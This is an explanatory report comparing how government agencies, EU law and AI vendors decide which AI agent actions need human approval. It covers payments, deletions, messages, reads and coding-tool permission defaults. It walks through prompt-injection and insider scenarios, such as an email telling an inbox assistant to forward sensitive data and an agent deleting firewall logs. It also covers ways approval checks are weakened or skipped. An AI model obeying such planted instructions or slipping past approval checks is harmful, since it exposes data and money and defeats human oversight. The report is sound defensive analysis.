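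Bank of Singapore, a private bank described in the same framework, gives its agents even less authority. The agents read a customer's tax filings, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow calls them, and they can't decide whether to accept a customer or grant credit. Designated staff validate and approve the memo.

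An approval step on tool calls alone would not give either company the same protection. Saving a score or a draft memo is harmless and easy to undo, so a rule based on the tool call would let it through. The harm comes later, when someone relies on the score to turn an applicant away. For decisions like these, the organisation has to put the checkpoint at the point in its own process where the result starts to affect somebody.

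### What the security agencies consider costly

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for human approval where an error would do serious harm. Their three examples are system resets, network egress (traffic that leaves the organisation's own network) and the deletion of critical records. Singapore's list also includes deletion, but not resets or egress, which reflect the security agencies' concern with attackers. An unplanned reset takes a service offline and can destroy traces of a break-in, and egress is how stolen data gets out.

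Taken literally, egress includes nearly every web page an agent opens. Few organisations could approve every request, so a workable rule would let the agent reach a list of known sites and hold requests to any others for approval. The replay by Waghmare and Sufi suggests that such a rule adds very few prompts.

The agencies also say that an agent's request to delete logs or audit records should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved it. Their guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that should have such power.

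Staff need old logs to discover what else an attacker has done, so losing them is harmful when there has been an attack. A severity score might still rank this deletion near the bottom, because the logs have little value on an ordinary day. The approver here should also be someone other than the requester, since the quarantine would achieve nothing if the insider could approve the deletion.

For other actions, the agencies propose that several agents should agree before a moderate-stakes action goes ahead, and that a high-stakes action should also need a person's approval. Agreement among agents may be a weak check, because agents that run on the same model or have read the same poisoned document can all make the same mistake. The agencies themselves warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. A person is a more independent check, provided the approval screen shows more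 than a summary of what the agents agreed.

The guidance leaves the rest of the classification to each organisation, which should rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It sets no thresholds for amounts of money or numbers of records, so a hospital and a small retailer can both follow it and end up with very different lists of actions that need approval.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' broadest recommendation is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process. Singapore's framework is far more permissive. Its case studies include payroll and hiring, which both involve sensitive personal data.

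Even agents given only low-risk tasks, as this advice recommends, need an approval step, because a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action. An agent told to free some disk space may try to delete an old archive of customer records because it is the easiest thing to remove. The agencies therefore want developers to build in controls that stop a system approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activity on its own. On this reading, approval is for actions that go beyond the low-risk task, and a company can't use it to justify giving an agent dangerous work.

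One scenario in the guidance shows why the agencies distrust wide access even when the agent works well. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through the agent changes contracts and approves payments. This sets off no alerts, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Human approval of each payment might have stopped the attack, but the approver would have seen a plausible request from a trusted source, possibly alongside a contract that the attacker had already altered.

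The advice to choose low-risk tasks is also hard to apply where agents are already in use. The agencies open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. Someone who runs an agent in a power company can do little to follow the advice short of switching the agent off, and will find the examples of serious errors more useful.

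The agencies expect the limit to loosen. They recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance gives no test for when these practices, methods and standards are mature, so an organisation under commercial pressure can decide for itself that they are mature enough.

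### Who draws the line

The six agencies say that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This is sound advice because a prompt injection that can get an agent to send a file to a stranger can also get it to treat sending the file as routine. Measurements of overconfidence by Kaddour and colleagues suggest that an agent may also misjudge its own work when no one is attacking it.

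The agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. People write the policy, and the agent whose action is in question cannot influence whether the policy applies.

IMDA says organisations may also let users set further boundaries on top of the organisation's own, because people differ in how much risk they accept. One customer may want to approve any purchase over $20 and another any over $500. It is safe to let users add rules in this way, but letting them remove the organisation's rules is riskier, because a tired user will remove the ones that interrupt most often, and someone other than the user may suffer from the resulting error.

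NIST's identity tenets separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and involve people as the stakes rise, according to Biometric Update. Organisations should apply them according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can reach. The tenets therefore guide system design more than they specify which actions need approval. A detailed practice guide will follow, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

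### Approving an action or stepping in

Official texts often treat human-in-the-loop oversight, where the agent waits for a person before it acts, as interchangeable with human-on-the-loop oversight, where the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene. The Australian Government addendum requires agencies to maintain oversight through one or the other, and its measures include "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions".

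Intervention is a weaker safeguard than approval. An agency could have a person on the loop by letting an agent delete records while an official watches a dashboard with a stop button, but if the deletion takes half a second, the official can't stop it in time. Intervention works for actions that take longer, such as sending 10,000 letters in batches, where someone who notices a problem after the first batch can stop the rest from being sent.

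The design part of the addendum does include approvals, but under what agencies "should" do. The Australian Government recommends "maintaining approvals for agent use of high-impact tools" and building safeguards into the decision logic so that agents can't bypass approvals. The first recommendation could mean that a person approves each use of a tool, or that a person approves the agent's access to the tool once, at the design stage. Under the second reading, an agency could follow that recommendation without ever holding an action for review.

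The same document is firmer about stopping agents and repairing damage. Agencies "must" design fail-safes, such as automatic rollbacks, and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which shut an agent down. Both are useful after something has gone wrong, but neither can recall a letter that has been sent or make a leaked secret confidential again.

NIST, NSA and CISA also focus mostly on limits and rapid response. Their practices include minimal access, clear written bounds on the task, monitoring, and mechanisms to block or terminate an agent quickly. They define the incidents they want to prevent as significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. An unauthorised transfer that an agent makes on its own initiative therefore counts, but the same transfer caused by prompt injection doesn't, because an attacker instructed it. A company that deploys agents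 has to worry about both, and an approval step before the transfer would work the same way in either case.

Staffing influences which kind of oversight an agency chooses. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) describes an exchange about oversight at a conference on 21 October 2026. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. A security lead at the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks, and preferred agents that do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Reserving a short list of actions for human approval would partly address both concerns, because a few approvals a day need far fewer staff than supervising every step.

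### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act contains no general list of actions that need approval. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
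- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

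These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

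The Act decides whether a system is high-risk by its overall use, while Singapore's triggers apply to single actions. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk under the Act, even though saving each score is harmless in itself. An agent that manages a shop's stock generally isn't high-risk, even if it can delete the shop's entire customer database. Singapore's framework would have a person approve that deletion, but Article 14 wouldn't apply to the agent.

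Even for a high-risk system, being able to override a result is different from having to approve it. A company could let its software reject applicants automatically, with a trained recruiter able to reverse any rejection, and argue that this meets Article 14. The EU's data protection law might still prohibit the arrangement, because it separately restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine.

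A general duty has advantages over a list because it covers systems that nobody had thought of when the law was written and doesn't force people to click through prompts for harmless actions. But it is harder to check. An auditor can count how many payments went out without approval, but people can disagree about whether a recruiter could "effectively" oversee 800 rankings. A right to reverse an output also helps little once an irreversible action has run. Because the oversight has to match the risk, prior approval may be the only design that works for a provider whose agent takes such actions, although the article never says so.

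The Act does require human confirmation in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

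## What AI developers and cloud providers reserve for human approval

Companies that sell AI agents, or software for building them, publish advice on which actions should wait for human approval. Like the governments, they name payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They disagree about whether reading data and making small edits should also wait, and Amazon gives two different answers in its documentation. These companies also choose their products' default settings, which apply to every customer who doesn't change them, including those who never read any guidance.

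### OpenAI's two triggers

In its practical guide, OpenAI tells developers to bring in a person when an agent fails repeatedly, such as when it still can't work out what a customer wants after several attempts. OpenAI also tells them to do so for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as cancelling a user's order, authorising a large refund or making a payment.

An agent that fails too often hands the whole task to a person. A customer-service agent transfers the customer to a member of staff, and a coding agent returns control to its user. This differs from approval because the agent has no action to propose. Software can easily enforce a limit on failures by counting retries or actions, but the limit catches only agents that have repeated trouble. An agent that cancels the wrong order on its first attempt never reaches it, so cancellations need a separate trigger.

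OpenAI's guide suggests using a tool's low, medium or high risk rating to trigger an automated check before a high-risk function runs, or to escalate to a person "if needed". The ratings alone don't determine which calls go to a person, so a developer could rate a payment tool high-risk and still have software check most payments.

OpenAI doesn't define a large refund either. It also lists refund approval as a good use for an agent, because the decisions involve judgement and exceptions. Presumably the agent should handle ordinary refunds and leave large ones to staff, but the developer has to choose the cutoff. One of the guide's code samples gives an order-management agent a tool for starting refunds and a sales agent a tool for placing purchase orders, with no approval step on either. The sample demonstrates how agents pass work to each other, and OpenAI may have left out approval to keep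 it short, but a developer who builds on it still has to add that step.

### When approval can stop

In its guide, OpenAI recommends human approval for high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It considers human intervention especially important early in a deployment, when it reveals failures and unusual cases. The guide contains no test for when confidence is high enough.

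An agent that has handled 300 cancellations correctly could still have a true error rate of about 1%. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent actions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is roughly the highest error rate that is still plausible after n correct actions.

Large payments need far more evidence. An agent would have to make about 30,000 transfers without a mistake to show that its error rate meets the 0.01% threshold for skipping a $2 review of a $20,000 transfer, and few companies make that many. An organisation can realistically gather enough evidence to stop reviewing small, frequent actions, but in practice it will have to keep reviewing large, rare ones indefinitely unless it accepts more risk than this calculation allows.

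The record also applies to only one version of the agent. OpenAI advises developers to build a prototype with the most capable model and then try smaller ones to reduce cost and delay. The old record is poor evidence of how a new model will behave, and it also becomes weaker evidence when the developer adds a tool or changes the instructions. A good record with honest customers also doesn't show how the agent would handle a prompt injection. A company that relaxes its approval requirements should be ready to restore them whenever it changes the agent or exposes the agent to new kinds of input.

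### Approving reads as well as writes

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a page for developers who use its Agent Builder, is much stricter. It says developers should always keep approvals on for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside software and data. This lets end users confirm every operation, "including reads and writes".

The rule covers reads because even a search query can leak private information. OpenAI warns that a model may send an MCP tool more data than the user expected, even without an attacker. For example, an agent looking for a hotel near a hospital might include the patient's diagnosis in its search. A user who sees the query before the agent sends it can block it.

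The two sets of advice conflict when a company uses MCP to connect its own database. The practical guide would let a support agent look up orders freely and require approval only for high-risk actions, while the Agent Builder advice would require someone to confirm every lookup. With eight lookups per customer and 200 customers a day, someone would have to confirm 1,600 lookups daily, and few people would read them all carefully. Approving every read makes more sense for services that outsiders run, because each query sends data out of the company.

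End users are also the wrong approvers for some actions. They can protect their own data, but a customer who has asked for a refund will confirm it, so the company needs an employee or a firm rule to protect its money.

The Agent Builder page recommends GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini for their resistance to hidden instructions, so it predates OpenAI's current models. Better models may make constant confirmation less necessary, but a query can still carry private data.

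### Amazon's two answers

The reliability page of AWS's Agentic AI Lens, a collection of advice, sorts actions into three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run without human involvement, medium-risk actions run while an operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. On the security page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, the decision about approval starts with the type of operation.

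| Class of action | Reliability page | Security page |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk read | Runs alone | Runs alone |
| High-risk read | Waits for approval | Runs alone |
| Low-risk, reversible write | Runs alone | Needs one reviewer |
| Medium-risk, reversible write | Runs, with an operator aware | Needs at least one reviewer |
| Payment, deletion or outside message | Waits if high-risk or irreversible | Needs stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers or through a separate channel |

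An organisation can't follow both the reliability page and the security page when an agent makes a low-risk, reversible edit, such as correcting a misspelt street name in a customer's record when the system keeps the old version. The reliability page lets the edit run without approval, but the security page makes it wait for a reviewer.

AWS relaxes the security rule with standing approvals, which it calls persistent trust grants. A reviewer could approve street-name corrections once, and later ones would run without a prompt. Each grant should cover only a specific command, form of input or resource, and the organisation should be able to audit and revoke it. High-risk operations should be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against "wildcard" grants, which approve every future operation of a type regardless of its details.

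Once such a grant exists, both pages allow the agent to make the street correction without human approval. They still differ on the first correction and on any edit that doesn't fit an existing pattern. These grants are nearly necessary for busy agents. If an agent makes 1,000 small edits a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take more than eight hours. AWS itself warns that sending every action to people leads them to approve without thinking, yet the security page's baseline would send them nearly every action of an agent that mostly writes.

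The two pages probably differ because they address different dangers. For reliability, the main worry is that the model makes a random mistake, which usually does little harm if staff can reverse it. For security, the worry is an attacker, who can use a reversible edit to prepare an irreversible theft. An attacker might get the agent to change a supplier's phone number, then send the company new bank details. When an employee calls the supplier to check, the attacker answers and confirms the details, and restoring the old number after the company has paid won't recover the money.

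An organisation could therefore use the security page's rule for agents that read emails, web pages or anything else an outsider can write. The reliability page's tiers suit an agent that works only with the company's own records, if outsiders can't add text to them.

The reliability page can be stricter about reads than the security page. It doesn't exempt them, so an organisation that rates access to salary files as high-risk would hold that access for approval. Under the security page's baseline, read-only operations proceed without approval, which is odd advice for preventing data theft. But AWS also recommends adding signals such as time of day, request frequency and recent anomalies, so a burst of reads at 3 a.m. could still go to a reviewer.

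### How AWS would enforce the tiers

AWS says fixed rules should determine an action's tier. A language model may provide a second check, but its output shouldn't be decisive if it was exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, since a prompt injection could mislead it too. The AWS reliability page describes putting the tiers into policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. This fits the security agencies' advice that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

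Some of Amazon's own tools make it harder to distinguish between actions. In Bedrock Agents, a developer can require confirmation for a single function, or use "return of control", which passes the function call to the company's application, which then decides what to do with it. Return of control is set for a whole group of actions, so if a group contains both order lookups and order deletions, the application receives all of them and needs its own rules to tell them apart.

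Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, has a supervised mode, with review of each action, and an autopilot mode, which gives the agent full autonomy for trusted workflows. AWS presents the two modes as an example of tiered oversight. But each mode applies the same level of review to everything the agent does, so a developer on autopilot gets no extra check before a risky action. The reliability page lists such uniform oversight as a mistake.

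### OWASP, Google and Microsoft

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, reserves human approval for "high-impact" actions. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the examples of deleting a user's documents, publishing social media posts and sending email. The approval step for a post can be in the posting tool or in the system behind it. Either way, the agent can't publish without approval by calling the tool in an unexpected order.

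OWASP attributes the danger to tools that do more than the job requires, permissions that are too broad, and too much autonomy. Human approval addresses only the last of these. OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's inbox with a tool that can also send mail. An attacker sends an email instructing the assistant to find sensitive information and forward it to them. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, log in with read-only access, or require the user to review each draft and press "send".

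For an assistant that only summarises mail, removing the ability to send is clearly better than requiring approval, because it prevents the attack without asking the user anything. Approval is useful when the assistant needs to send mail as part of its job. OWASP's approach would shorten most approval lists, because companies often give agents tools they never need.

OWASP (2026) has since released a new edition of the list, with updated rankings and research drawn from thousands of security incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security firm Citadelo, the advice on excessive agency changed little and still includes human approval of high-impact actions.

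Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly tells app developers to strictly limit the model's tools and Android permissions, and to require human approval for all high-impact operations. It warns of unauthorised access to data, system compromise, financial loss and harm to users. A developer could count any operation that could plausibly cause one of these harms as high-impact and require approval for it. That would include some reads, such as opening a user's private messages.

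Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* is more useful for finding gaps in an approval list than for writing one. It relates the ten risks that OWASP (2025) listed for agents to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. The risks are ways an agent can go wrong, such as following goals planted by an attacker or combining legitimate tools in an unsafe way. Microsoft points out that an agent can chain tools, act with someone else's identity and keep working across sessions.

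Approval rules for individual tools can miss a risky series of actions. If a company has rated reading a file, summarising it and filling in a web form as low-risk, an agent can use all three to send a customer's details outside the company without human approval.

### CodeBuddy's defaults

The settings in released products are more specific than most advice, because software has to have a definite rule for each action. Tencent's CodeBuddy is a good example. The table combines the description of CodeBuddy in IMDA's framework with two pages of Tencent's documentation, *Security* and *Permission Rules*.

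| Action | Default in the command-line version |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No prompt inside the project folder or other trusted folders, but a prompt elsewhere |
| Edit a file | Prompt, with approval lasting for the session. Writing outside the project folder needs explicit permission |
| Run a shell command | Prompt, with approval lasting for the project or command. Two common download commands, curl and wget, are blocked |
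| Make a network request | Prompt |
| Use an outside tool through MCP | Depends on allow, ask and deny rules. A newly connected server also needs a trust check |

Letting an agent read any file in the project is convenient but risky, because project folders often contain a file of passwords and access keys. Tencent recommends always denying access to such files, but users have to add that rule themselves. A user who doesn't know about it may let the agent read the keys without asking for approval.

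A bigger problem is that a stored approval can let a shell command run before CodeBuddy checks whether it is dangerous. Tencent promises that CodeBuddy will ask again about suspicious commands a user has already allowed, but the order of checks in *Permission Rules* doesn't fully support this. CodeBuddy applies deny rules first, then allow rules from trusted sources, and only then the safety check for dangerous commands.

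Tencent's system would still prompt for approval in IMDA's example of a familiar download command that also writes an unexpected file, but for a different reason. It splits combined commands into parts and runs them without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule. But a single dangerous command can still match a broad rule. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "git", the standard tool for managing versions of code, lets an agent check a project's status and also push changes to its main shared copy.

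Users can create broad rules without noticing. When someone chooses "Yes, don't ask again", CodeBuddy stores the most stable opening part of the command, so later commands with the same opening can also run without approval. CodeBuddy also checks trusted allow rules before "ask" rules, so one developer's personal allow rule could override a request for approval. A team that wants to enforce a boundary should therefore write a deny rule.

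A project downloaded from the internet can include its own allow rules, so a malicious project could try to approve its own commands. CodeBuddy doesn't let those rules skip the safety check until the user marks the folder as trusted. Because trusting the folder affects many later prompts, the user should read the project's rules first.

"Default" also means different things across Tencent's products. According to Tencent's *SDK Permissions*, the default mode in the kit for developers who build their own agents requires confirmation for all tool operations. In the command-line version, the default lets the agent read trusted files without confirmation. A company that tests one version and deploys the other will get different approval prompts.

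### Defaults in other products

Other products require approval for different actions. According to OpenAI's *Permission modes*, the ChatGPT desktop app can read and edit files in its workspace without asking, but asks before using the internet or going beyond that workspace. CodeBuddy would ask before making the same edits. MiniMax's *Permissions and Safety* lists edits, deletions, commands and reads outside the workspace among the actions that may need approval in its coding agent, MiniMax Code.

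MiniMax also requires human approval for actions requested through remote control or messaging channels. Basing the rule on where an instruction came from is sensible because someone who messages the agent may not be its owner. A request to delete a folder may be suspicious if it arrives through a group chat, even if it would be fine when typed by the owner at the computer.

Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes two levels of protection for tools that change Salesforce data. Automatic approval of these tools is off by default. If a developer turns it on, tools that deploy software or delete data still require approval unless the developer changes the setting for that tool. This is better than a single switch because a developer who is tired of approving small edits can stop those prompts and keep the ones for deletions.

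### Purchases, messages and logins

An agent that works for a consumer may need to buy things, write to people and log in to accounts. All three usually require the internet, so the ChatGPT desktop app's default would make the agent wait for approval before going online. But permission to go online is too broad to count as approval for these actions. For example, someone who lets an agent compare the prices of washing machines hasn't agreed to buy one.

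A purchase needs its own confirmation that shows the item, the seller, the total price and the delivery address. IMDA suggests that users set an amount above which they must approve a purchase, which would spare them prompts for routine groceries. In OWASP's mail example, the user reviews every draft and presses "send", which works for a few emails a day but not for an agent that confirms hundreds of bookings.

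IMDA suggests letting the user take over when the agent reaches a field for a password or access key. This hides the password or key from the agent only if the software stops recording the screen and keyboard while the user types. Once an agent is logged in to someone's email account, it can reset passwords for other accounts and write to anyone in the address book, so the user's consent to log in shouldn't count as consent to those actions.

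### Switching the prompts off

A strict approval default protects only users who leave it on. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance on, so the agents act with the developers' full permissions and little human oversight. It gives no figure for how many do this.

Providers differ in how easily users can stop approving actions themselves. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must first enable automatic review or full access in the settings, and then select it. With automatic review, software decides whether to grant the agent's requests for extra access, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI warns that automatic review can make mistakes. Full access lets the agent edit any file on the computer and run commands with network access, without approval.

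Tencent's CodeBuddy has a bypass mode that skips most approval prompts but still prompts the user before a few catastrophic commands, such as one that erases the user's home folder. In Salesforce's bypass mode, every action runs regardless of the safety guardrails. Tencent provides a setting that disables CodeBuddy's bypass mode, and a team can put it in the configuration file that all its developers share.

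### What the providers gain

These companies sell the systems they advise on, and some of their interests favour fewer approval prompts. An agent that keeps stopping looks less capable and saves the customer less time. OpenAI ends its practical guide by describing agents that automate entire workflows and inviting businesses to contact its team. Treating approval as an early stage suits that message, since customers will use agents more as they remove the prompts. But the advice also has independent support from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in phases.

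Providers also have reasons to show more prompts, which cost them almost nothing and can shift blame to users. Tencent tells users that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. If an approved command deletes the wrong files, Tencent can point to the user's approval, even if the command was too technical for the user to understand. A provider with this protection has less reason to remove prompts that nobody reads.

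Some providers also earn money from the approval process. The AWS security page directs readers to Amazon services for pausing work, notifying reviewers, storing the context for each decision and keeping logs. Auth0, which sells identity software, lists a lack of human approval among the risks in *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks*, and the code samples use its own product.

Although the providers sell agents, their recommendation to require human approval for payments and deletions is easy to trust because IMDA and the security agencies, which don't sell them, give much the same advice. OWASP is less commercial than the providers, but its AI security project accepts industry sponsors. More caution is reasonable where a provider recommends fewer checks without giving a way to measure when they are safe to remove. AWS gives a partial measure. It tells organisations to look for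 signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust their risk tiers, but leaves them to decide how much fatigue is too much.

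## The same ten actions under different guidance

To make the sources easier to compare, the table below applies six sets of rules to the same ten actions. The rules come from IMDA's framework, the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners, the AWS reliability and security pages, OpenAI's practical guide, and the defaults that Tencent documents for CodeBuddy. None of these organisations has rated the ten actions, so the marks are interpretations, and a careful reader could dispute some of them.

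"Notify" means the agent acts and an operator stays informed. "Silent" means no rule settles the case. A mark is "stated" if the source names the action or a class that plainly includes it. All other marks are inferences from more general rules.

The answers also depend on details, so the table is based on these assumptions. The customer record is in the company's database and holds a name, an address and past orders. The file is in the agent's project folder, and the shell command runs the project's tests. The email answers a question about a delivery. Several developers share the code branch, a separate line of work on the same code. The account belongs to an employee, not to the agent. Nobody has saved any approvals. The marks follow each source's general rules, not its case studies.

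| Action | IMDA | Six agencies | AWS reliability | AWS security | OpenAI guide | CodeBuddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | Silent | Silent | Proceed | Proceed (stated) | Proceed | Silent |
| Edit a project file | Silent | Silent | Proceed | Approve (stated) | Proceed | Approve (stated) |
| Run a shell command | Silent | Silent | Proceed | Approve | Silent | Approve (stated) |
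| Email a customer | Approve (stated) | Approve | Approve | Approve (stated) | Approve | Silent |
| Refund $30 | Approve | Silent | Notify | Approve (stated) | Proceed | Silent |
| Refund $3,000 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve (stated) | Approve | Silent |
| Delete a shared code branch | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve (stated) | Approve | Approve |
| Deploy to production | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
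| Widen an account's access | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve | Silent |
| Reject a job applicant | Approve | Forbid | Approve | Approve | Approve | Silent |

Of the 60 cells, 46 contain an answer and 14 do not. In six rows, all the answers match. Under the sources' guidance, the agent could read the customer record without approval but would need approval to email the customer, refund $3,000, delete the branch, deploy to production or widen the account's access. The answers differ in the other four rows.

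This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the sources state only nine of the 46 answers outright. Two sources state the same answer in only two rows. IMDA and the AWS security page both name messages to outsiders, and the AWS security page and Tencent both require approval for edits. None of the six has a general rule that names production deployment, so they agree on it only if every reader treats deployment as high-risk. CodeBuddy's answer also depends on the agent deploying through a shell command.

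The results also depend on the choice of documents. If OpenAI's Agent Builder page replaced its practical guide, the sources would disagree on the first row too whenever the agent reached the database through MCP, because that page says users should confirm reads as well as writes.

IMDA recommends denying a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Cline's *Permission Handling*, which documents a kit for building agents, describes the opposite default, in which a tool that the developer hasn't listed in the policy is switched on and runs without approval. If a developer forgot to list a refund tool, the agent would therefore pay refunds without asking.

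### Routine edits and commands

Coding products differ on file edits as much as the written guidance does. Claude Code's documentation lists nearly the same defaults as CodeBuddy's, including how long an approval for an edit or a command can last. *Manage approvals and permissions*, a page for users of Microsoft's VS Code editor, describes a different default for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex edits files in the workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but asks before it uses the internet or anything outside the workspace.

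A rule based on location seems better than one that treats all edits alike. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help scientists run large computations, agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without approval, but need approval to write anywhere else in the home folder. The developers added the approval requirement because a write made without approval to a startup file, or to the agent's own settings, could change what the agent is permitted to do. An ordinary edit to a project file is easy to undo if the project keeps old versions, but an edit that turns off future approval prompts can do harm long before anyone thinks to undo it.

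Shell commands are harder to sort because the same tool can list a folder or erase a disk. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) sorts them by effect. Its agent may run tests freely but must ask before deleting a branch, pushing code to a shared repository, sending a message or changing shared permissions. This rule is in the model's instructions, so the agent decides which category a command belongs to. The six agencies advise against leaving that decision to the agent.

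Even running tests can be risky, because tests are programs, and an agent that can edit files freely can put almost any command into a test and run it. A company that exempts both edits and tests from approval has in practice exempted most commands, and must rely on whatever limits the agent's environment imposes.

### Small refunds

The $30 refund produces the widest spread of answers:

- IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions and gives no minimum, so the refund waits for approval if a refund counts as a payment.
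- The AWS security page requires stricter approval for financial transactions of any size.
- On the AWS reliability page, the refund falls between two tiers. It is low-risk but only partly reversible, so "notify" fits best.
- OpenAI's guide names only "large refunds", which implies that small ones can proceed. But it also names payments without mentioning size, so a reader who counts refunds as payments would require approval.

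None of the guidance gives a threshold, but a company can calculate one by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error. If a review costs $2, checking a $30 refund is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. For a $3,000 refund, the break-even error rate is 0.067%. If the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, reviews are worthwhile for refunds above $200. That cutoff should be lower if customers learn which claims go unchecked, because the error rate will then rise.

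IMDA's scale of autonomy would allow such a cutoff, and the $30 refund could then proceed without approval. The mark in the table is based on the list of triggers because IMDA uses that list to tell organisations which actions to reserve for human approval.

### Approval or a ban

Rejecting a job applicant is the only action in the table that a source would forbid an agent to take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and hiring is hard to describe as either. But their guidance also suggests mandatory human approval for decision-making steps, so an employer that had already given hiring work to an agent could cite that line and claim to comply.

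A ban and an approval step can lead to very different treatment for the applicant. With an approval step, the agent can queue hundreds of rejections for a recruiter to accept one after another. If the agent is banned from proposing rejections, a person has to make the decision, although that person may still rely on the agent's ranking.

There is also less agreement on deployment and account access than the table suggests. All the marks in those rows are "approve" or "silent", but Dayos, whose IT agent IMDA presents as a case study, bars the agent from production deployments and permission changes. So a company could follow the triggers in IMDA's framework and let its agent deploy with approval, or copy Dayos and not let it deploy at all.

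The six agencies do forbid one kind of access change outright, which is an agent modifying its own privileges. A ban makes sense here because, after a single careless approval, the agent might be able to remove the approval step and do everything afterwards without review. A ban also makes sense where no available reviewer could judge the action. But if a qualified engineer can inspect a deployment before it runs, requiring approval protects the company and still lets the agent help.

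### Why the sources disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources are trying to prevent different harms. CodeBuddy's defaults protect a developer's computer and code, so they don't specifically address refunds or hiring, and CodeBuddy accounts for six of the 14 silent cells. The security agencies are concerned with break-ins. They never mention routine emails to customers, but they want approval for traffic that leaves the organisation's network, which includes those emails. IMDA also considers unfair treatment, so it covers decisions about people as well as changes to data.

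The sources also apply their rules to different things. OpenAI's guide rates whole tools, the AWS security page classifies types of operation, and CodeBuddy matches the text of a command. The six agencies consider single actions only after judging the whole task acceptable. A company that looks only at the action would rate an edit to a spreadsheet of applicants' scores as a low-risk write, while one that considers what the spreadsheet is for would treat the edit as part of a sensitive task.

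The sources also use words such as "sensitive" differently. IMDA gives personal and confidential information as examples of sensitive data. OpenAI wants oversight of "sensitive" actions but doesn't define the term. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of products, uses "sensitive operations" to mean file edits and commands for coding agents, but the checkout step for ChatGPT Agent. Each use is reasonable in its context, but a company that took the meaning of the word from one source and the rule from another could require approval for the wrong actions.

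The word "irreversible" causes a similar problem with email. Several of the matching marks in the email row depend on reading it literally, as covering every message. If one shop exempted routine delivery updates and another kept the literal rule, the agreement in that row would disappear.

Finally, the sources differ on who gives approval. CodeBuddy asks the developer at the keyboard, who usually knows what the agent is working on. On the AWS security page, the approver is either the person using the application or a separate reviewer, who gets the request through a queue or by email and may have no access to the application in which the agent runs. A developer can tolerate a prompt for every small edit because the context is at hand, but a separate reviewer would have to open a file of background material to judge even a one-line change.

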